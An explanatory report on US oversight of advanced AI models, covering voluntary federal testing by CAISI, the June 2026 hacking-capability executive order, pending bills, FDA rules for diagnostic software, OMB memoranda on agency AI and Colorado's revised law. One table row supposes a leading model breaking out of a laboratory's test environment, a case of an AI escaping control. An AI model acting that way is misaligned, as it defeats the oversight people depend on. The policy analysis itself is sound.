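
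## US federal testing agreements and the June 2026 executive order

The federal government tests some models before release, but no law requires developers to submit them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does the testing under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 President Trump added a second voluntary review, run largely by security agencies and aimed at models that are good at hacking.

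### CAISI's agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary.

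The agreements let officials evaluate a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing probably matters most for weapons, because someone who knows which details are secret can judge whether a model's answer reveals any of them.

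By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. NIST doesn't break the figure down by risk or timing, so it's unclear how many evaluations dealt with biology or finished before a release. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking and software development. CAISI has also published evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which were available to download without anyone's agreement. Otherwise the public learns of CAISI's findings mostly from what developers choose to put in their system cards.

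NIST's announcement mentions no pass mark and no penalty for a bad result. It describes the agreements as a way of sharing information and driving "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disliked CAISI's findings could presumably release the model anyway. A developer can also decline to take part. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

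### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with others. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed version allows 30, according to lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

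The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

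A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public release may come much later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offers three days still meets the terms of the order.

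The order doesn't list the tests officials should run during that time or require them to write a report. It gives them no way to delay a release if they find something alarming, and it rules out using the review to create a licence or permit. This part of the order doesn't name CAISI, though the commerce secretary must be consulted through the director of NIST.

Under the order, the purpose of the partners' early access is to promote innovation and make critical infrastructure more secure. If a model can find software flaws and a bank or power company gets it a few weeks before attackers do, its engineers can repair some of those flaws in time. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools. The designation is thus at least as much a way to give defenders a head start as a check on the developer.

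Law firms have told clients to take the order seriously even though it's voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasises the lasting mechanisms it creates, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review period. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and says the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

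### What a hacking benchmark misses in biology and chemistry

Only cyber capabilities determine whether a model is a covered frontier model. A model that gives novices real help towards a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The revoked 2023 order covered biology directly.

For the leading general-purpose models, the gap may be small in practice. A model that is strong in one technical field tends to be strong in others, so a model that is strong in other fields would probably also be good enough at hacking to come under review. Once officials have access, the order does not prevent them from asking the model about pathogens or toxins, and CAISI can also test it under its own agreement. But the order requires a benchmark only for hacking, so these other tests depend on whether the developer and officials choose to do them.

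The designation does not cover specialised models. A protein-design model such as ESM3 can't break into a computer, so it would score zero on the benchmark even if it could help someone develop a weapon.

Adding a biology test to the order wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the order's remedy is suited to software flaws. Engineers can often fix a flaw within 30 days of learning about it, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. For a model with dangerous biological knowledge, stronger filters or limits on who can use the model would probably be more useful, but the order gives officials no power to require either.

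### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that it was finished and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking capabilities, in line with the order. The White House wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

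There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Its questions could leak into training data, and a detailed hacking test could help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, so the White House could publish how long a review normally takes, what officials do with a worrying result, and whether a developer may advertise that its model has been reviewed. Until it does, a hospital that hears a model has had a federal review can't tell how long officials tested it.

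In October the Federation of American Scientists published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening the order. It argued that the country shouldn't accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Officials could answer much of this objection by publishing a list of the models they have reviewed and the general kinds of test they used.

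### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. They wanted comments before formally introducing the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a shorter bill that covers only the most powerful models.

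Both texts would require a developer to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments by release day, much as California does, and both would rely on federally licensed private verifiers. Neither would require the developer to submit its model to the government before release. The table draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

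| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the verifier judges | Compliance with the law and the adequacy of safeguards | The adequacy of safeguards; a separate annual audit checks compliance |
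| The government's part | CAISI licenses verifiers and evaluates models | The Commerce Department licenses verifiers and can order an extra assessment at any time |
| Emergency power to stop a model | No | Yes |
| State laws | Blocks laws aimed at model development for three years | Blocks state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date |

Unlike the three state laws, both texts define a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Neither definition explains how a verifier should weigh a benefit like faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. Under both definitions, a very useful model could also pass with a higher risk than a less useful one.

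Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must report at least every six months, so a developer could release a new model between reports. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, which the secretary can renew. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

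California lets a developer release a model on the same day it truthfully reports a dangerous test result, but the FRONTIER Act might not. The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present before anyone has been hurt, so the secretary could arguably issue an order based on the test result alone. But the developer doesn't have to publish that result before release day. Unless the verifier or a whistleblower had warned the secretary earlier, the order would come after the first customers had the model, and weights that people had already downloaded couldn't be recalled.

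The June draft would give CAISI a basis in statute and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. It would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. The draft would forbid any government to use information that a developer shares with CAISI to regulate the activity that the information concerns. Developers would therefore risk less by being candid, but officials who learned of a dangerous capability this way might be unable to act on it.

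### Blocking state laws

The June draft's three-year block on state laws could apply to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It exempts general laws, common-law claims and rules on how people use AI, so a state could still regulate an employer's hiring tool. The section establishing CAISI would also expire after three years. If Congress renewed neither provision, the states would regain their powers at the same time as CAISI, which licenses the verifiers, lost its legal basis.

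The FRONTIER Act's permanent block covers fewer subjects, but they are the ones these state laws deal with. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and duties that already exist, such as those in California's SB 53, are arguably not new. California's proposed AB 1 might survive in part. The block on outside assessments would cover its state-assigned evaluators, but the blocked subjects don't clearly include a state's power to suspend a dangerous model.

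State law could also be gone before the federal tests and testers exist. The block on state law has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and verifiers would start work a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take a client. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns of the same gap in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect.

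Either bill would be hard to pass. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing can start quickly. CAISI carried out its 40 evaluations without waiting for a statute, and officials wrote the framework in two months. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days just to write the rules for verifiers. Testers working under an agreement can also change their methods immediately, whereas an agency normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments before changing a binding rule.

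The stronger argument may be about cooperation. Developers have been giving CAISI model versions with reduced safeguards, and they might be less forthcoming if a bad result could lead to a ban. A company compelled by law can hand over only what the statute lists and have its lawyers answer any further questions. This is presumably why the June draft restricts what governments may do with the information.

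Confidentiality makes it easier for developers to show unreleased models without revealing them to competitors, and for officials to use classified knowledge of weapons. But a statute could protect secrets just as well. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests and let developers redact the published versions.

### The case for mandatory testing

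Voluntary testing covers only the companies that agree to it, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Political pressure, like that on Meta, can make a large firm with many government dealings more likely to agree, but it would probably work less well on a start-up. Even a company that has signed could withdraw as soon as a test goes badly.

A legal duty would also let the government set the standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) objects that companies now decide which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes a federal scale of hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level and independent examiners inside the companies. The scale would cover cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, including the biological and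 chemical weapons that the executive order doesn't cover.

Regulators know much more about nuclear materials than anyone does about advanced models. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even chemical and biological capability. A compulsory test with a poor method could pass a dangerous model and give it an official endorsement. If the government develops its methods together with the companies it tests, as OpenAI suggests, those companies will influence what counts as dangerous. Khan proposes that the government take their advice but publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and leave the final wording to the public body.

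### A mandatory test with a deadline

OpenAI's proposal, published in June, would eventually require the most capable models to undergo CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for lack of staff or any other reason, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models.

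Suppose, using invented figures, that the law gives CAISI six weeks to evaluate each model, each evaluation takes one team four weeks, and CAISI has three teams. If four developers each submit a model in the same week, the teams finish three evaluations after four weeks and the fourth after eight. The fourth developer can release its model after six weeks, when the evaluation is half done. Over a year, three teams can complete 39 evaluations, so if developers submit 60 models and major updates, at least 21 won't be fully evaluated. A developer that expects a bad result can also try to submit when CAISI is busy.

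With six teams, CAISI could handle all 60 submissions if they were spread evenly. Khan doubts that computing costs would be the main obstacle at $100 million a year. She expects more difficulty paying scarce experts, whom AI companies also want to hire, and covering the cost of setting up classified computing. She also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors for roughly five leading developers when government staff could test the models, perhaps sooner and more independently.

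Khan suggests replacing the automatic release with a limited extension. In the example, two more weeks would be enough to finish the fourth model. The developer could still release the model after a bad result. Khan considers this the design's weakest point for catastrophic risks, because neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit can undo a mass-casualty attack.

Anthropic has proposed that the government be able to block or reverse releases that fail its tests, which Khan compares to aircraft certification. If the law set no deadline for testing, a shortage of testers would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. An understaffed CAISI would hurt the public under OpenAI's version, but under Anthropic's it would hurt developers, who would then have a reason to lobby for its budget.

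## Medical devices and government services in the United States

A developer can decline an evaluation by CAISI, but a company may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells software for diagnosing patients. In the United States, language models come under older rules for particular products, such as medical devices, and under White House instructions to federal agencies about the AI they use and buy. The country has no general equivalent of the EU's high-risk list.

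Suppose a company builds an assistant on another developer's language model and sells it to hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In hospitals, a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history, and the assistant suggests diagnoses with reasons. At the VA, it reads a veteran's medical records and recommends whether to grant a claim for disability benefits.

### When the assistant is a medical device

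The legal definition of a device, given in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, covers software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A product sold as a diagnostic assistant fits this definition, but a general chatbot doesn't normally become a device just because a doctor asks it about a rash.

Congress exempted some decision-support tools in 2016. The law has four conditions, described in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), and software must meet all of them:

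1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and recognised clinical references.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software.

The assistant meets the first condition if it reads the radiologist's written report and not the scan. The fourth condition is harder for a language model to meet, because the reasons it writes out may be plausible but have little to do with how it reached its answer. Links to the relevant guideline and to entries in the patient's record would give the doctor firmer evidence to check. A version for patients would generally be a device, according to the training company CITI Program.

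FDA's current interpretation is in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version that critics considered too strict. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA issued it without asking for public comment. The agency's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the text never mentions AI. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, cites a researcher who thinks FDA has reversed its position on two uses in radiology. Those uses presumably involve report text, since the exemption still excludes software that analyses images.

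If the assistant is exempt, FDA requires no evidence before sale. The company normally decides for itself whether the assistant is exempt, much as a provider does under the EU's high-risk rules. FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, but it doesn't explain which generative functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026).

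### Evidence before sale and plans for later changes

Most new devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo.

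No single accuracy score applies to all of these devices. A maker typically tests its software on patient data that it didn't use in development, compares the results with a reference such as a panel of specialists, and argues that the software performs well enough for its stated purpose. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January 2026. Developers have had less official advice on this testing since then.

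A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission. To avoid one, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and the effect on the device's risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as each passes the tests in the plan.

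For example, the plan for the diagnostic assistant might allow a new version of the language model if it misses at most as many serious illnesses as the old version on 2,000 stored cases. A version that fails can't be released under the plan, and if the plan covered only adults, extending the assistant to children would need a new submission. The duty to pass a test is unusually clear here, though the maker proposes the test. Twelve of the 86 authorisations referred to such plans.

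### The first device built on a language model

FDA has authorised at least one device that uses a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the clearance of UpDoc, prescription software that helps adults manage insulin, to 23 December 2025. Its maker announced it in June 2026 as the first software device with language models that talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). That claim is hard to check from device names alone. FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that use large general models, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

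IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, a vendor's account of FDA's decision summary, explains that UpDoc's conversation component records blood glucose, meals and symptoms, while a separate component carries out dosing instructions defined by a doctor. The language model therefore doesn't choose the dose, so the clearance is weak evidence that FDA would accept an assistant whose model proposes the diagnosis.

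### Why open-ended answers are hard to validate

When software looks for one disease in one kind of scan, testers can mark its answer right or wrong. The diagnostic assistant is harder to test because it accepts anything a doctor types. Even 20 symptoms, each present or absent, make about a million combinations, before counting the ways to describe them or the doctor's follow-up questions. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

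Testers can try only a sample of cases. If they find no dangerous answer in 300, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A hospital group that uses the assistant 100,000 times a year could still get up to about 1,000 dangerous answers in that time. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 cases without a failure, all similar to those of the hospitals' future patients. Specialists would have to grade many of the answers, and they often disagree about which diagnoses belong on a list.

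The discussion paper's main idea is to assess a device somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes two stages. The maker would first run large numbers of automated tests on the finished product, covering safety, clinical skill and performance on unfamiliar cases. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Less demanding options include running the device on past cases, or in the background during real care without showing doctors its answers. The most demanding option would be a prospective study with patients, which not every device would need.

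According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For instance, clinicians might regularly review a sample of the answers a device gives in use. That could catch problems no benchmark would reveal, but the first patients would bear more of the risk, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year.

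None of this is a requirement yet. FDA stresses on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026.

### The benefits assistant

FDA doesn't review software for deciding benefit claims. The VA's use of the assistant instead falls under memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

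Agencies must presume that certain listed uses of AI are high-impact, including deciding claims for critical federal benefits and diagnosing patients. The presumption applies when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, even if a human has the final say. An official who concludes that a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The rules have no compute threshold, and under the memorandum agencies can't treat any AI as too simple to be covered.

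Before using the assistant on real claims, the VA must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. An agency that can't inspect the model may query it and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get results back. The first method is safer because a vendor that has seen the test cases could tune the product to them.

The memorandum sets no pass mark. Suppose the VA runs 1,000 closed claims through the assistant, and experienced staff find that 960 of its recommendations are correct. Its overall accuracy is 96%, but if 50 of the claims involve toxic exposure and 20 of the 40 errors are among them, its accuracy on those claims is only 60%. The memorandum doesn't determine whether the VA should then approve the assistant, exclude exposure claims or reject it.

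The VA must also complete an impact assessment before deployment, covering the assistant's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Afterwards, the VA has to monitor the assistant, train its operators and, where appropriate, give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Appeals will mostly reveal wrongful denials, because few people appeal an overpayment.

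The chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system if following them would increase risk overall or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the practices where feasible. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a veteran probably couldn't sue the VA for skipping a test.

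### How agencies have applied M-25-21

Civilian agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They classed 12% as high-impact. Government Executive (2026) puts the number of high-impact uses at 445, of which 215 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

The April deadline had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the VA had answered the compliance questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or returned them to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued uses that fell short. NASA hadn't finished the independent review of its one high-impact use, and several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

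Agencies rarely used waivers, perhaps because reclassifying a system is easier. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory as not high-impact, which removed the duty to test them. Across government, agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed were high-impact but then decided were not. Many argued that the AI wasn't a "principal basis" for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all.

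M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the federal uses of AI presumed to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter about similar tools.

The argument that a human makes the decision also depends on having enough staff. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department official called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts.

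The most serious gap at the VA involved two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which clinical staff were using even though the department hadn't identified either as high-impact. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) treats such use as high-impact, which would require testing before deployment. VA officials had compared the chatbots to a search engine, and the inspector general found that the department had no way to identify records written with AI if it later needed to look for errors (FedScoop, *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*). The VA accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

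The benefits assistant is close to something the VA wants. In July, the Government Accountability Office's chief scientist told Congress that the department expected generative AI to help with tasks up to the "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*). Thomas also cited a review of the VA's existing automation for death benefits, which found legal or procedural problems in almost all the automated decisions and letters. That finding supports testing the letters and legal steps as well as the recommendation, although it doesn't measure how well a language model would do.

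The public can learn little about the tests themselves. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question on whether an agency has tested a deployed high-impact use, and the agency can answer it without publishing an error rate.

### What sellers of language models must supply

A second memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". It applies to any language model an agency buys, whatever its use, and requires contracts to hold models to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It exempts national security systems and models obtained under a free open-source licence, though agencies should still check the open-source models.

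Agencies must ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. These cards often include benchmark scores and known risks. An agency may also ask for the methods and results of bias tests, scores for honesty or accuracy, and details of red-teaming. The memorandum doesn't set a minimum score or require sellers to run new tests. OMB acknowledges that a reseller may have trouble getting documents from the original developer.

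These documents would help the VA a little with its benefits assistant. A general accuracy score might help the VA avoid a poor model, but a test of political bias won't show whether the assistant gets the rules on toxic exposure right. The seller also doesn't have to show whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The government has some leverage, because agencies should make compliance a condition of payment and can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation.

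Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the two principles to its contracting staff in a May 2026 letter. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to an American version of the EU's high-risk rules. It would have required companies to manage the risks of AI used in important decisions, assess its impact and take care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed the act to 30 June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the attorney general said he wouldn't enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

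The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, which sounds broader than the federal "principal basis" test. But the new law drops the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

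Colorado's replacement AI law mainly keeps requirements for notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). Companies will have to prepare documents and notices in time for the decisions the law covers, but they won't have to test a tool or assess its impact before deploying it. The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by the day the law takes effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, but a company that never measured it may not know that its tool discriminates.

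### What each kind of rule misses

The rules on devices and agency decisions apply based on how a model is used, whereas the EU Code and California's SB 53 apply mainly based on training compute. The table shows how both kinds of rules apply to four cases.

| Case | Rules based on use | Rules based on the model |
|---|---|---|
| A small model recommends denying valid claims | Covered by M-25-21 if the output is a principal basis for decisions | Too small to be covered |
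| A leading model gives a chatbot user help towards a biological weapon | Not covered, because the user has declared no regulated purpose | Covered by the EU Code and SB 53 |
| Doctors consult a general chatbot that nobody sold as a medical product | Often missed, as at the VA | The developer must test for large-scale harm, not for missed diagnoses |
| A leading model breaks out of a laboratory's test environment | Not covered, because nobody has put it to a regulated use | Partly covered, though lawyers dispute how far |

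Testing for a particular use is the better way to find everyday errors, because many of them don't come from the model. The benefits assistant might read the wrong veteran's file or apply last year's rules, and no test of the model alone would reveal either error. The assistant might also be accurate on its own but do harm because hurried staff approve whatever it recommends. Testers can detect this only by studying the staff and the software together.

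But this approach requires someone to say what the product is for. Sellers and agencies can describe a use so that it falls outside the rules, and a person planning an attack won't disclose their intended use. Testing the model itself avoids this problem and can happen before anyone has chosen a use. It can also spare each hospital and agency from having to find the same flaw, provided the developer tells them about it.

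FDA's discussion paper proposes letting the developer of a large general model voluntarily file confidential information about it with FDA. Companies that build medical devices on the model could refer to the file in their own applications, so FDA could read test results that the device maker has never seen. The device maker would still have to show that its own product works on patients, and it would depend on the developer to update the file when the model changes.

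## Technical standards from NIST, ISO and the European standards bodies

The EU's high-risk rules, the state laws and the White House memoranda contain little detail on how to run a test, but technical standards could supply it. Committees of engineers, company staff and officials write these standards at the international bodies ISO and IEC and at their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. In the United States, NIST publishes its own guidance. All of these documents are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a court makes them binding.

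### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

In the EU, CEN and CENELEC write a standard at the Commission's request. The Commission then reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal, as it explained in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity. Under the Commission's request for AI standards, this presumption applies only to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act that the standard covers. For those requirements, the company doesn't have to persuade an inspector that its method is good enough. The inspector can still find that the system breaks the law, but has to justify that finding even though the company used a method the Commission has approved.

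*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces this design to EU product safety law and contrasts it with the EU's other digital laws, such as its data protection law. The design works well for toys, where engineers largely agree on what is dangerous, but they agree much less on what makes a ranking of job applicants unfair.

The United States has no general presumption of this kind, but some states have referred to standards in their AI laws. Texas's 2025 AI law offers a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave a similar defence to companies that followed NIST's general AI framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, until the state replaced the act. California's SB 53 gives standards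 less weight. A large developer must describe how its own framework incorporates national and international standards, but could presumably answer that it incorporates few.

A customer can also write a standard into a contract. If a hospital group requires its supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the supplier is in breach if it loses the certificate, even though no law requires one.

In a negligence case, a published standard is evidence of what careful companies do, but it doesn't decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges that sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and the court rejected the excuse that most other owners didn't supply radios either. A developer that followed NIST's guidance could likewise lose if it skipped a cheap and obvious precaution that the guidance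 didn't mention.

### Process, measurement and pass marks

How much compliance with a standard shows about a model depends on what the standard covers. A management standard sets out the process an organisation should have. For the hiring tool that shortlisted one group at 0.70 of the other's rate, it would require a procedure for choosing the minimum ratio and a named person to approve the result. A test standard would specify how to select the CVs and how to calculate the ratio and its uncertainty interval. Only a performance standard would set the minimum ratio itself, and so determine whether 0.70 is acceptable.

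There are several management standards for language models and a few documents on measurement, but almost nothing on what score a model needs to pass. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main ISO and NIST frameworks in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* and found that these frameworks provide a structure for governance but typically no common set of metrics.

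### NIST's draft on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, gives developers detailed advice on testing general models for dangerous abilities. NIST released this second draft in the last weeks of the Biden administration. NIST's web page *Guidelines* (2024) set a deadline of 15 March 2025 for public comments, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version. Before that deadline, President Trump revoked the executive order that was part of the draft's legal basis.

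The draft has seven objectives. Developers should identify how people might misuse a model, plan for it, protect the model from theft where necessary, measure the risk, add safeguards before release, monitor misuse afterwards and disclose how they managed all this. They may meet each objective in whatever way they consider appropriate and proportionate.

NIST advises developers to make a forecast before training a model, using evidence from "proxy models", which are models already in use with capabilities similar to those of the planned one. The evidence should cover what those models can do, how often people misuse them and how well their safeguards work. The developer then adjusts for the differences between the models and estimates how uncertain the forecast is.

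For example, a developer's current model might score 60% on a private biology test and a rival's larger model 75%. The developer forecasts that its next model will score 70% to 85%, and it plans to add stronger safeguards if the score reaches 80%. Because the forecast includes 80%, NIST would advise testing more often during training and planning for the stronger safeguards now. Otherwise, the developer could finish the model before learning that it needs them, which could delay the release.

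Such a forecast can easily be wrong. NIST acknowledges that it is uncertain how a model's size, data and computing power relate to what it can do. It therefore suggests giving experts unfinished versions of the model for open-ended experiments, which might reveal an ability that no proxy model had.

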